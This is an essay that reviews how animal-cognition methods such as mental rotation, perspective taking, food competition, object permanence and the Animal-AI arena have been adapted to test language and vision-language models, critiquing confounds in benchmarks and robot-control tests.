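A token count may also measure something other than rotation. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) uses mental rotation as a test because gradually turning a shape is hard to put into words. A model that can't rotate the shape may instead write a long description of the cubes, much as GPT-5.2 did with its rotation tool. The length of that description would depend more on the number of cubes than on the angle.

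Errors are easier to record. In the brain-imaging study, people's accuracy fell from 97% at 45 degrees to 74% at 180 degrees, so errors can increase with the angle when a task is hard enough. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) measured accuracy by angle in a perspective-taking task and found that the effect of angle differed between models. One model scored about 75% at every angle, and GPT-4o-mini scored close to chance on spatial questions.

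Those two flat results mean different things. A model that is guessing will have a flat line whatever method it uses, but a steady 75% could mean that the model, like the pigeons, has a method that doesn't depend on the angle. A falling line would also be ambiguous, because turning a solid object can hide some of its parts. An experimenter would need to compare pairs with different angles but equally visible parts. SPACE would suit this comparison well, because its programmatic design would let an experimenter choose the angles and report the accuracy for each.

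A neural network processes a picture through a series of layers, and researchers can also check after which layer the correct answer becomes available. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation* describes work by Tyler Bonnen and colleagues (2026) on networks that judge whether two views show the same object. The longer people took on a problem, the later the layer at which the solution appeared. That layer is probably the closest match to response time so far, though the task was related to mental rotation rather than a direct test of it. Outside researchers also can't inspect the layers of most commercial models.

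Even a perfect match with human timing wouldn't show how a machine solves the problem. *Imagery May Arise from Associations Formed through Sensory Experience* describes a robot, Darwin XIII, whose response time rose in proportion to the angle of rotation, as Shepard and Metzler had found in people. The robot had learned which view of an object usually follows which. It could therefore have reached the answer by stepping through remembered views, with more steps for larger angles, without rotating a three-dimensional image.

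## Perspective taking: imagined viewpoints and what another individual can see

The term "perspective taking" covers both the spatial ability to imagine how a scene looks from another position, whether or not anyone is there, and the social ability to work out what another individual can see or knows and to act on it. A subject can have one ability without the other. For example, a computer program can calculate the view from an empty chair without any notion of other minds, and an animal can notice that a wall blocks a rival's view of some food without imagining what the rival sees instead.

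Psychologists also separate perspective taking into two levels of difficulty, as *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* describes. Level 1 is judging whether someone can see a thing. Level 2 is judging how it looks to them, for example that a 6 on a table looks like a 9 from the other side. Children can do Level 1 earlier than Level 2. Adults do Level 1 quickly by following the other person's line of sight. Level 2 takes them longer, and their response times rise as the other person's viewpoint turns further from their own.

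### Three mountains and an array of objects

The best-known spatial test is the three mountains task, which Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder published in 1948. A child sits in front of a model of three mountains and has to show how it would look from other positions. Young children often pick their own view, a mistake Piaget called egocentrism.

Maria Kozhevnikov and Mary Hegarty introduced a paper test in 2001 that involves no other person at all. The page shows several objects, and the test-taker has to imagine standing at one, facing a second, and pointing to a third. SPACE includes a version of this test, with small pictures of objects scattered over an image or digits scattered over a text grid. This is one of its published grids:

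```
0 3 0 0
1 6 0 0
0 7 2 0
0 4 8 0
```

The solver stands at 7, faces 2, and has to give the clockwise angle to 1. The options are −115, 165, −135 and −75 degrees, with negative angles to the left.

Counting columns from the left and rows from the bottom, 7 is at (2,2), 2 is at (3,2) and 1 is at (1,3). From 7, the object 2 is one step to the right, which is 90 degrees clockwise from the top of the page. The object 1 is one step left and one step up, which is 45 degrees anticlockwise from the top, or −45. The answer is the second direction minus the first:

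−45 − 90 = −135

The same subtraction works for every item, although most need some trigonometry to find the two directions. The calculation doesn't require imagining oneself in the scene. Someone who did imagine it would find 1 behind them and to the left, which rules out 165 and −75 but leaves −115 and −135. With options this close together, calculation may work better than perspective taking, the ability the test is named after.

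### SPACE's scores in 2024

The table shows the percentage of correct answers that Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported. Chance was 25%.

| | Images | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4V | 28.0 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 55.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.8 | 50.0 |
| People | 80.0 | 75.0 |

All three models were close to chance with images and far above it with text, while people did slightly worse with text. Ramakrishnan and colleagues treat the image and text versions of this task as closely matched, unlike the two versions of mental rotation. The questions match, but the text grid gives the exact row and column of every object, while the solver has to estimate them from a picture. The models could usually name the pictured objects and tell which was further left, but calculating an angle requires more precise positions.

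The most likely explanation for the difference is that the models could often do the geometry once they had the coordinates. If so, both the text and image scores are weak evidence about whether the models could imagine another viewpoint. Giving a model the picture along with a list of the objects' coordinates would test this explanation. If its score rose to the level of the text version, locating the objects was the main problem.

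### How far the viewpoint turns

A model's accuracy at different angles gives a better idea of the method it uses. The rotating figure task in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* shows a room from above, with a person standing in it and a symbol such as a 6 on the floor. Some questions ask whether the person can see the symbol (Level 1), and others ask what it looks like to the person or whether it is on their left or right (Level 2). In early trials, the models had trouble telling which way the person was facing, so the researchers added an arrow.

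All four models were OpenAI models from 2024 or 2025. The Level 1 questions were fairly easy for o4-mini. Whatever the angle, it was right at least 81% of the time about whether the person could see the symbol. Level 2 was much harder. GPT-4o-mini had to name the symbol the person saw, and it was right 82% of the time when the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer but only 7% of the time when the person faced roughly the opposite way.

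The reasoning model o4-mini, by contrast, did worst at intermediate angles, scoring 28% and 32%, compared with 45% at the smallest angles and 57% when the person faced roughly the opposite way. The researchers suspect that the reasoning models used a simple rule for someone facing them, swapping left and right and turning a 6 into a 9. That would explain why the middle angles were hardest. If the models had been rotating the scene gradually, as people seem to, the largest angles should have been hardest.

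In the hardest questions, the picture had a symbol on each side of the person, and the model had to say what the one on the person's left or right looked like. o3's accuracy fell from 77% at the smallest angles to about 30% at the largest. The researchers didn't test people on these pictures, so there is no human score to compare.

### A monkey behind a card

In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 103 publicly available models on a similar question. Each picture shows a card with characters such as "81" and a toy monkey on the far side of the card, and the model has to choose what the monkey sees. The models averaged 9.0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. In 76% of all answers, they chose the camera's view.

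But the answer that Wang and colleagues scored as correct is doubtful. According to the paper, the card stands upright and the monkey faces its back. The monkey would see a blank card or, if the card were see-through, a mirror image in which a "d" looks like a "b". They counted "p" as correct, which is how a "d" looks from the opposite side of a card lying flat. None of the four options was a blank card, so a model that worked out the scene correctly might have found no right answer and chosen the letter printed on the card.

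Wang and colleagues also gave 24 of the models two simpler tasks. The models averaged 90.4% on recognising that the monkey's view differed from the camera's, 26.1% on rotating the characters with no monkey involved, and 10.3% on the full task. They conclude that models have the component abilities but can't combine them. That doesn't follow for most of the models, because 26.1% on the rotation task is about what guessing would produce. The conclusion has better support for a few models, such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 100% on recognising the different view and 50.5% on rotation but only 33.9% on the full task. Even for these models, the doubtful answer key could explain the difference.

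### The widest gap in SpatialGen-Bench

SpatialGen-Bench, the set of 14 spatial tasks that *Show, Don't Tell* introduced in July 2026, includes 35 questions about directions from a different viewpoint. People answered 91.4% of them correctly. The best system, OpenAI's image generator GPT Image 2, marked its answers in a picture and scored 40.0%. That 51-point gap was the widest of any task, and the next widest was 31 points, for judging how objects are placed relative to each other.

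GPT-5.4 scored 31.4% on the perspective questions. There were so few questions that the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT Image 2 is only three answers, which could be chance, but the gap between either system and people is far too large to be chance.

However, the text models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. This makes the comparison with people less informative, because written reasoning can make a large difference on spatial tasks, as it did for GPT-5.5 on *MazeBench*. GPT-5.4 might have done much better if it could have worked through the geometry in writing. The benchmark also doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

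Some researchers are trying to make models imagine the other viewpoint more literally. *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Bigverdi, 2026) describes a model that receives a photograph with an X on the floor, generates a rough picture of the view from the X, and then judges whether an object would be nearer or further away, or on the left or right. This is much closer to what a child does in the three mountains task. Replacing the generated pictures with noise, as Zhu and colleagues did with mazes, would test whether the model's answers depend on them.

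### Chimpanzees competing for food

For a long time, chimpanzees did badly on tests of whether they understood what others could see. In a typical test, a human helper looked at or pointed to the container that held the food, and the chimpanzee had to follow the hint. *Do Tonkean macaques perceive what conspecifics do and do not see?* reports the criticism that such tests lack ecological validity, meaning that they don't resemble daily life. Primates rarely get food by cooperating with a helpful human, but they often compete with each other for it.

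In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues published a series of experiments built around that rivalry. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes the layout. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee waited in rooms on opposite sides of a third room, which contained two pieces of food. Each could look under a partly raised door and see the other looking. Then the experimenters opened the doors. A dominant chimpanzee takes whatever food it can see, so the subordinate had a chance only at food that the dominant didn't know about.

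In the key condition, a barrier hid one piece of food from the dominant chimpanzee, while the subordinate could see both pieces. The subordinates preferred the hidden piece. According to *Chimpanzees strategically manipulate their environment to deny conspecifics access to food*, some waited to take it until the dominant had left or was facing away, and others seemed to distract the dominant with greetings or sexual offers.

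A subordinate could get the same result by watching where the dominant went and heading for the other piece. To rule this out, the experimenters sometimes released the dominant later, so the subordinate had to choose before the dominant had moved towards either piece. *Gaze following* describes this control.

### Dogs choosing whom to trust

In a cooperative test called the guesser-knower task, one person, the knower, watches someone hide food in one of several containers, while another, the guesser, is out of the room or can't see. Each then points to a different container, and a dog chooses one. Michelle Maginnity and Randolph Grace reported in 2014 that dogs tended to follow the knower.

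The task is meant to test whether a dog can use what a person saw earlier, not just what they can see now. But the knower and the guesser behave differently during the hiding, so a dog that succeeds may simply prefer people who stayed in the room or kept their eyes uncovered.

Amelie Catala and colleagues tested that explanation in 2017 with 16 dogs. In the critical condition, both people stayed in the room and turned their heads in the same way, but only one could see where the food went. The dogs still preferred the knower.

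### The behaviour-reading objection

These controls remove particular cues, but a more general objection remains. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* notes that an animal that follows another's gaze may simply be responding to a cue. The same objection applies to the food competition, where a subordinate might have learned from past fights to avoid food that a dominant has faced with no barrier in between. It could then choose correctly from the direction of the dominant's head and the position of the barrier, without any idea of seeing.

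The delayed release doesn't answer this, because the subordinate could have noticed which way the dominant was facing before the doors opened. Catala's control doesn't fully answer it either, since a dog could use the same rule about a clear line between a face and the food. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* still takes the chimpanzee result as evidence that chimpanzees take account of seeing as a mental state. The chimpanzee experiment alone doesn't require that explanation, though it may be the simplest one for a whole range of experiments.

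A better control uses something the animal can know only from its own experience. In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues let some apes learn that a barrier was see-through from close up, and others that a similar-looking one was opaque. The apes then watched a film in which a person stood behind such a barrier while someone moved an object. Those that knew the barrier as opaque tended to look towards where the person would wrongly expect the object to be. Both groups had watched the same behaviour, so if they had relied only on a rule about visible behaviour, they would have had the same expectation.

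Researchers could give language models a similar test. One group of runs would start with pictures taken through a tinted screen, and the other with pictures showing that the screen blocks the view. All the runs would then get the same scene of a person behind the screen.

### A director who can't see everything

The director task is one of the closest existing tests of this kind for multimodal models. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* adapts it from experiments with adults. A person called the director stands behind a four-by-four set of shelves, facing the viewer, and asks for an object. Some compartments have closed backs, so the director can't see what is in them. If he asks for the topmost star and the highest one is in a closed compartment, he must mean the highest star he can see.

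o3 chose correctly 97% of the time when the closed compartments held no competing object, but only 37% of the time when they did. For o4-mini, accuracy fell from 66% to 17%. Scores were higher when the shelves were presented as text, but the pattern was similar, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation.

The test has no human scores either, but adults made mistakes in the original experiments, which Boaz Keysar and colleagues published in 2003. They sometimes reached for an object that they knew the director couldn't see.

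### What a written story leaves out

Most social tests for language models have been short stories. A character puts something in a box and leaves, someone else moves it, and the model has to say where the character will look for it. Models often do as well as people on these, but small changes to the stories can make them fail.

A story also includes much of what the animal had to work out for itself. The chimpanzee experiment might become "A barrier hides the banana on the right from the dominant chimpanzee. Which banana should the subordinate take?" In the real experiment, the subordinate had to notice the barrier, work out that it blocked the dominant's view, and realise that this mattered. The written version states the first two facts, and its question reveals that they matter.

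The rival and the food are missing too. A subordinate chimpanzee that chose badly could lose the food or be attacked, but a model that answers wrongly loses nothing it was trying to obtain. A two-option question would also rule out waiting for the rival to leave or distracting it, which were among the most interesting things the chimpanzees did.

### Games against an opponent

Games restore some of what the stories leave out, because the subject has an opponent and its choices have consequences. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) used two games to study mentalization, which means inferring other people's beliefs and intentions and using them to guide one's own choices. The study compared 251 people with 2,099 model agents, which were separate runs of a few models from 2025.

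In the inspection game, the subject plays an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while an employer simultaneously chooses whether to inspect. The employer is a program that adapts to the employee's choices, and the subject earns more by predicting what it will do. People worked in 34% of rounds. GPT-4.1 worked in only 5% and earned much less, apparently because it kept shirking whatever the employer did.

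The researchers then required the model to predict the employer's choice before making its own. GPT-4.1's average payoff per round rose from 0.37 to 0.56, about the same as the 0.55 that people earned. Its predictions were better than chance, so it could evidently anticipate the employer to some extent but made little use of this until it had to make a prediction. GPT-5, which reasons before answering by default, earned 0.53 without being required to predict.

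But better prediction doesn't explain all of the improvement. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more when it had to make predictions, though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so part of the benefit may have come from breaking a habit.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs, the most sophisticated of which took into account that the player was trying to predict it. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. But GPT-5 had a written record of the last ten rounds and no time limit, whereas people had three seconds per choice and relied on memory. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would have made the comparison stronger.

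They also fitted mathematical models of different strategies to the choices. In the inspection game, the best fit for both people and GPT-5 was a strategy that takes account of how one's own choices will affect the opponent. The fit is more informative than a score because it makes it less likely that GPT-5 was just repeating whatever had worked before. The behaviour-reading objection still applies, because the opponent was a program whose choices depended on earlier rounds, so a player could learn how it reacted without attributing beliefs to it.

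Both games also prompt the subject for a choice in every round and make it obvious that the opponent matters. Since GPT-4.1 did much better when the prompt required a prediction, a test that never mentions the rival's point of view might give very different results from one that does. To find out, researchers could put the model in a simulated room with a rival that takes any food it can see, and tell the model only to collect as much food as possible.

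## Simulated worlds in which the model acts

Animal-AI is a three-dimensional simulated room in which the subject has to move around to get food. Researchers in London, Cambridge and Valencia released it in 2019 for programs that learn by trial and error. In 2024, another group connected language models to it and compared them with children.

### The arena and its ten levels

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes the arena as a fenced square 40 units wide. The subject controls a sphere one unit across that can move forwards or backwards and turn on the spot. The subject sees through a single camera and receives a reading of its own speed, a rough substitute for an animal's sense of its own movement.

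Coloured balls stand in for food. Yellow and green balls both add points, but a green ball also ends the episode (one attempt at one task). Touching a red ball or a red patch of floor deducts points and ends the episode. Orange floor deducts points for as long as the subject stays on it. The score also falls steadily from the start, so a slow subject scores less than a fast one. Experimenters can add walls, ramps, tunnels and pushable boxes, or simulate darkness by sending the subject a black image.

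Beyret and colleagues kept the agent's body simple because legs and hands would add reasons for failure unrelated to the ability under test. They point out that an animal experiment relies on some basic functions, such as moving around and wanting the food, and that the experimenter needs to know the animal has them.

The Animal-AI testbed contains 300 tests, each in three slightly different versions, for a total of 900. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) lists the animal experiments on which the testbed's ten levels are based.

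| Level | What the subject has to do | Related animal tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach food in an open arena | None, since any animal can feed itself |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better of several rewards | Y-mazes, delayed gratification |
| 3. Static obstacles | Get around walls, ramps and tunnels | Detour tasks, escape boxes |
| 4. Avoidance | Reach food without touching hazards | Variants of the Y-maze |
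| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Work out where unseen food must be, or knock it off a ledge | T-mazes, radial arm mazes |
| 6. Generalisation | Repeat earlier tasks in new colours | Usually a control, not a test |
| 7. Internal modelling | Keep going when the lights go out | Radial arm mazes in the dark |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Find food that has gone out of sight | Hidden-food tests |
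| 9. Numerosity | Choose the larger number of rewards | Choices between quantities |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use objects to get food | Trap tubes, string pulling |

The purpose of some of these tests changed in translation. For the Y-maze, the Animal-AI Olympics website cites a study that tested which handling treatments dairy cattle prefer. The cattle had no wrong choice, because the experimenters wanted to learn their preferences. In the arena, the designers decide what each ball is worth, and a subject that prefers the smaller ball fails.

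### From a hidden companion to a rolling ball

The object permanence tests are an example of how an animal experiment was adapted for the arena. In 2011, Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara published experiments with chicks only a few days old. A young chick imprints on an object, becoming attached to it and trying to stay close. The experimenters moved that object out of sight and watched where the chick looked for it. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes a version with two screens, one of them too small to hide the object. Searching behind the larger screen suggests that the chick has some idea of where the object could be, beyond a general tendency to look behind things.

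In the arena, a ball of food replaces the companion and rolls or drops behind a wall under simulated gravity. An experimenter working with animals can step in during a trial, for instance to stop it once the animal has chosen. The original Animal-AI didn't allow this, so its designers sometimes started the subject on a raised platform that it could leave but not climb back onto, which made the first choice final. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) shows a later version in which the subject can't move until the ball has dropped behind the wall.

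The simulated version keeps the basic logic of the experiment but loses the chicks' lack of experience, which is what made their behavior interesting. A chick that searches in the right place at a few days old has had little chance to learn how hidden objects behave, but a developer can train an artificial agent on any number of rolling balls. If the agent then passes, the result shows that it can find hidden balls, but has no bearing on how much an animal knows without practice.

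### The 2019 competition

Sixty teams spent four months training agents for the Animal-AI Olympics. They had the arena and all its objects but not the tests, and when they submitted an agent they learned only how many tests it had passed. *Challenge Accepted* (McGill, Beyret and Halina, 2019) explains that the organisers wanted entrants to face the tests as animals do, without knowing the tasks in advance.

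Beyret and colleagues had shown why this matters by training two agents. One practised only on small square mazes and solved 99% of new mazes of that type, 78% of slightly larger ones and 41% of circular ones. The other practised among randomly placed walls and scored 64%, 70% and 39% on the same three types. Beyret and colleagues emphasise that the second agent's performance dropped less, although the first still scored higher on every type. The second agent started from a lower score, so its smaller drop is only weak evidence that it had learned a more general skill.

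The competition agents did well on Y-mazes, where the best one passed 88.4% of the tests, and badly on anything more complicated. The best score was 25.6% on object permanence and 9.5% on tool use.

Crosby and colleagues also ran a simple hand-written program that steered towards food-coloured pixels. It passed 40.7% of the tests involving support and gravity, while the entries that beat it overall averaged 30.6%. Many of those entries failed to recognise food in the upper half of their view, apparently because they had trained mostly with food on the ground. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence of whether they could predict where something would fall. On the numerosity tests, the program passed 41.1% and the same entries averaged 40.7%. The program couldn't count, so evidently many of these tests can be passed without counting.

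### How children did

Voudouris and colleagues turned 40 of the tests, four from each level, into an online game for children aged 6 to 10. The children watched a two-minute video about the rules and could repeat the tutorial rounds as often as they liked. They steered with the arrow keys and had twice as much time per task as the agents. Of the 107 children who provided any data, 59 finished all 40 tasks. Voudouris and colleagues excluded seven of these 59 for doing badly on the first level, which left 52 for analysis. They applied the same rule to the competition agents, which left 30.

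The children earned 61% of the available points on average, and the agents earned 34%. The two groups did about equally well on the first two levels, and both did badly on tool use. The agents also did much worse at simply reaching food when the walls and floor changed colour, which suggests that they had learned to rely on the arena's usual appearance.

In 2019, Beyret and colleagues estimated human performance at close to 100%. The children's average fell below the average pass mark, although at least six children solved each task. These figures may overstate how well children in general would do, because those who found the game too hard or boring were probably less likely to finish it. The children's results are still a much better standard than the designers' guess.

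### Connecting a language model

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, gave the same 40 tasks to three language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The competition agents had chosen an action at every time step. Doing that with a language model would have cost too much, so the models wrote short scripts with three commands:

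- Go(10) moves the sphere about ten units forwards, and a negative number moves it back.
- Turn(90) turns it 90 degrees to the right, and a negative number turns it left.
- Think("...") lets the model write down its reasoning and has no effect on the arena.

After each script, the model received one picture of the arena and its remaining health, a running score that rose when the model collected food. It could look back at earlier pictures and scripts from the same episode, but it started every task with no record of the other tasks. It could send at most 30 scripts per episode.

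The prompt included advice to state the distance and angle to each ball and a warning that food might be behind the model. It also stated how far the sphere moves, and that transparent walls block the way, grey blocks can be pushed, and the lights may go out.

Mecattaf and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to work out what a test measures from its wording if the test takes place in a 3D world. That is true of the individual tasks, which came with no description, but the general advice gave away quite a lot. Models could read that grey blocks are heavy and need a longer run-up, which an animal would have to discover for itself. The advice is less of a problem for the comparison with children, because their video also introduced the objects.

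Each model attempted every task three times. Mecattaf and colleagues compared the results with those of the ten best competition agents and all 59 children who had finished the game.

The models passed some of the tests on levels 1 and 2, and occasionally one on levels 5, 6 or 8. They never did better than the top competition agents. The children scored higher than the models on every level, although on levels 4, 5, 9 and 10 the models' very low scores fell within the range of the middle half of the children's scores.

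A second experiment on the first three levels added a worked example, with pictures of the objects and an expert's moves. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, Gemini got worse on both, and Claude improved on level 2 but got worse on level 1. These changes don't mean much, because each level had only four tasks. Consistently passing one task instead of failing it would raise a model's score on that level by 25 percentage points.

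All three models date from 2024, and there appears to be no published run of the 40 tasks with the models of late 2026.

### How much the controls cost the models

A child playing the game sees the arena change continuously and can let go of a key as soon as the ball is straight ahead, but a language model receives no new picture until its script has finished. Mecattaf and colleagues give the example of a model that makes a half turn to look behind it. The ball may pass through its view halfway through the turn and be gone by the time the next picture arrives.

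This is a particular problem for the object permanence tests, because the model needs to see the ball go behind the wall. According to the prompt, the model gets three pictures at the start, which might show the ball before and after it disappears. If the ball disappears while a script is running, the model may never see which way it went. It then has to search the arena without that information, which is a different task from the one the chicks faced.

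Steering was also difficult. Mecattaf and colleagues often saw a model line up almost correctly, miss the ball slightly and end up beyond it. The prompt may have made this worse. It told the models to keep adjusting until the ball was in the centre of the picture, but it also told them never to turn by less than 25 degrees, although the arena allows turns as small as 6. Suppose the ball is 20 units away and the model is facing 12 degrees to one side of it. If the model goes straight ahead, it will miss the centre of the ball by

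20 × sin 12° ≈ 4.2 units

or about four times the width of its own body. To correct the error without breaking the rule, it has to turn too far one way and then part of the way back. The prompt also forbade combining Go and Turn in one reply, so each attempt to turn, look and move used up at least two of the 30 scripts.

The models' failures on the higher levels are therefore hard to interpret. If a model can't reliably reach a ball in an open arena, its failure to find one behind a wall could easily have the same cause. Voudouris and colleagues left out children and agents that did badly on level 1 for much the same reason.

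### Is the arena ecologically valid?

Mecattaf and colleagues call their setup ecologically valid. They argue that ordinary benchmarks use tidy descriptions with a single correct answer, whereas models in real use will face "a complex, noisy world".

The arena restores two important demands that multiple-choice questions remove. A model that misjudges a distance overshoots, sees the result and has to recover, instead of just getting a question wrong. It also has to notice that a wall matters, whereas a question about the wall would draw attention to it.

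But the claim is much weaker if ecological validity means resemblance to the conditions in which the subject normally uses the ability. A bare arena with coloured balls doesn't look like any animal's habitat, and most people use language models to write, program or answer questions. The arena isn't especially noisy either, because in the original testbed the designers gave each type of object its own colour to make the tests easier. The arena most resembles settings in which people might use a model to control a robot or a video game character, but Mecattaf and colleagues don't test whether arena scores predict success at either.

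The same paper acknowledges most of the problems with control and proposes remedies. Researchers could let the model choose an action at every time step, remove the limit of 30 scripts, or put all 40 tasks in one long context so that the model could learn from one task to the next, as the children could. These changes would make the comparison with children fairer, but cost was the main obstacle in 2024.

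Mecattaf and colleagues also suggest training the models on simple navigation examples, or building them into a larger system with its own memory and controls. Training would help separate steering from reasoning, but the results would no longer describe the model as its developer released it. Practice on level 1 alone seems a reasonable compromise, since the children also had tutorial rounds.

### Giving the agent legs

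Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz (2024) take almost the opposite approach in *Articulated Animal AI*. They replace the rolling sphere with a four-legged body with eight joints because they consider the sphere unrealistic. Since the agent has to learn to walk, they add a level before food retrieval that places food directly in front of it, and a final level that tests walking on rough ground. They also replace the coloured danger zones with holes. In the causal reasoning test, the agent has to push over a plank to bridge a trench.

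They also randomise the tests, which is a clear improvement because an agent can't pass by memorising a layout. The legs are a more doubtful improvement. They are necessary for studying how an agent controls its body, but they make the object permanence test harder to interpret, because an agent may know where the food is but fall over on the way. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz report no results for any agent, so it isn't clear how often this would happen.

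### Robots and their controls

Tests with robots show how much a model's score depends on how researchers connect it to a body. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a small test by the data company Toloka in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a real two-armed robot. When the model worked from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two tasks. When it had to choose from a list of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded only 25% of the time on the easier task.

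At Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Claude plays robotics*. When models directed a simulated robot arm without help, the best one completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. On a smaller set of these tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it was given a cursor that showed what was at a point in the picture and how far away it was.

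Eleven of their tests are closer to animal experiments. The model steers a simulated robot dog using a forward-facing camera, while a separate program moves the legs. In one test, the model follows coloured markers along a winding path and has to find its way back after they vanish. This resembles route retracing in SPACE, except that the model has travelled the route itself. In other tests, the model has to navigate mazes, deal with invisible walls, or notice that a turn has stopped short. Claude Mythos Preview had the highest combined score, 54 out of 100.

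Berman and colleagues found that a compass reading improved the score of every model they tried it on, while most extra visual aids did little or nothing. They conclude that models mainly have trouble keeping track of where they are. The agents in the Animal-AI competition had a reading of their own speed to help with this. Mecattaf and colleagues mention no such reading for the language models, so its absence may be another reason those models scored low.

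Berman and colleagues also paused the simulation while the model generated each command. Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every few seconds. An animal that reacted that slowly would fall over, so these scores show what a model can do when the simulation is paused between commands.

Models can be much better at programming a robot than at steering it. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 program a real robot dog, it finished every task that a human team had completed, and did so at least ten times as fast. Yet in informal trials, also with a real robot dog, Berman and colleagues found no model that could steer it once around an office using only its camera. The models missed openings to corridors or wrongly concluded that they had turned down one. In another trial, Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass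 door and charged at the door.

### A humanoid in November 2026

According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models now hold the top two places in the company's ranking of robot control systems, ahead of systems designed specifically for robots. Playground has also tracked five benchmarks since January 2025, counting a task as reliably done if the best system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts. The share of tasks that met this standard rose from 25% in August 2026 to 43% in November.

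In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The practice episodes are something like the children's tutorial rounds, and the new scenes make it harder for a model to succeed by repeating a memorised sequence of movements.

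GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Forty of Astra's successes came from four tasks that it completed in every episode. Three were playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. The fourth was walking to a goal, which every other model also did in every episode. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

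Most of these tasks test whether a model can handle objects, and none comes from animal research. The walking result is the most useful one for animal tests, because experimenters can now take basic movement for granted, as they do with a chick. If the humanoid watched a ball roll behind one of two screens and then walked to the wrong screen, poor steering would be a much less likely explanation than it was for the models of 2024.

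## When a failure is the fault of the test

A subject can keep track of an object and still search for it in the wrong place, and poor steering is only one possible cause. In experiments on dogs and hidden objects, the problem was a piece of the apparatus, and researchers took about two decades to establish that.

### Dogs and the movable container

Psychologists first used hidden-object tasks to test Jean Piaget's theory that children's thinking develops in stages. Animal researchers then adapted the tasks for many species, as *In what sense are dogs special?* explains. In the easy version, the reward disappears while the dog watches, and dogs usually find it. In the harder version, known as invisible displacement, the experimenter moves the reward behind a screen inside a container, and the dog has to infer from the empty container where the reward is.

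The early results conflicted. Gagnon and Doré reported in 1993 that dogs searched accurately, but later researchers suspected that the dogs were using cues. In *Invisible displacement understanding in domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)*, Fiset and LeBlanc (2006) examined two of these cues, the container's final position and the experimenter's behavior. A dog that just goes to the container's final position will pass if the experimenter puts the container down beside the correct screen and fail if she puts it down elsewhere, so neither result shows whether the dog kept track of the reward.

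In 2014, Corsin Müller and colleagues found that using a container lowered dogs' scores even on visible displacement, which requires no inference. The container itself was therefore causing errors, so low scores on the harder invisible displacement task were weak evidence that dogs lose track of hidden things.

Other measures suggest that dogs have object permanence. Zentall and Pattison (2016), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, report that dogs can follow an invisible displacement and remember the object's location for a considerable time. They also found evidence of object permanence with a procedure that tests whether an animal reacts to an outcome that should be impossible. *People permanence*, a study of 75 pet dogs, replaces the food and its container with a person who hides behind one of two screens. The dog watches that screen move next to an empty one before being allowed to search.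 The study concludes that dogs represent an owner who has disappeared.

The physical setup of a test can change its result. Experimenters usually test apes through cage bars and dogs in the open, which makes comparisons between them doubtful. Clark and Leavens (2019), in *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions*, put dogs inside a child's playpen and had a person point to the correct cup. In one of their two experiments, the dogs behind the barrier did no better than chance. In both, the barrier made dogs more likely to choose no cup. Counting those trials as wrong choices would have made the dogs look worse at understanding pointing than they were. Likewise, counting an answer as wrong when a language model runs out of tokens before giving one would make the model look less capable than it is.

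### Numbers and tokens

In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, the journal version of their paper, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz compare the dogs' container to how language models receive numbers. Models have often made mistakes adding large numbers, but the cause may be how the tokenizer groups the digits rather than an inability to reason about quantities.

Suppose it groups digits in threes from the left. The sum 1234567 + 890123 then reaches the model like this:

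```
123 | 456 | 7    +    890 | 123
```

The last token of the first number is a single digit, while the last token of the second covers three digits. Grouping from the right lines them up:

```
1 | 234 | 567    +    890 | 123
```

Voudouris and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which grouping digits from the right greatly improved models' arithmetic. With the digits grouped this way, the model can add 567 to 123 and carry anything left over. If regrouping removes most of the errors, the model could evidently already add. That doesn't help someone who gets a wrong total from an ordinary sum, so the original score still fairly describes the model's performance with the standard grouping.

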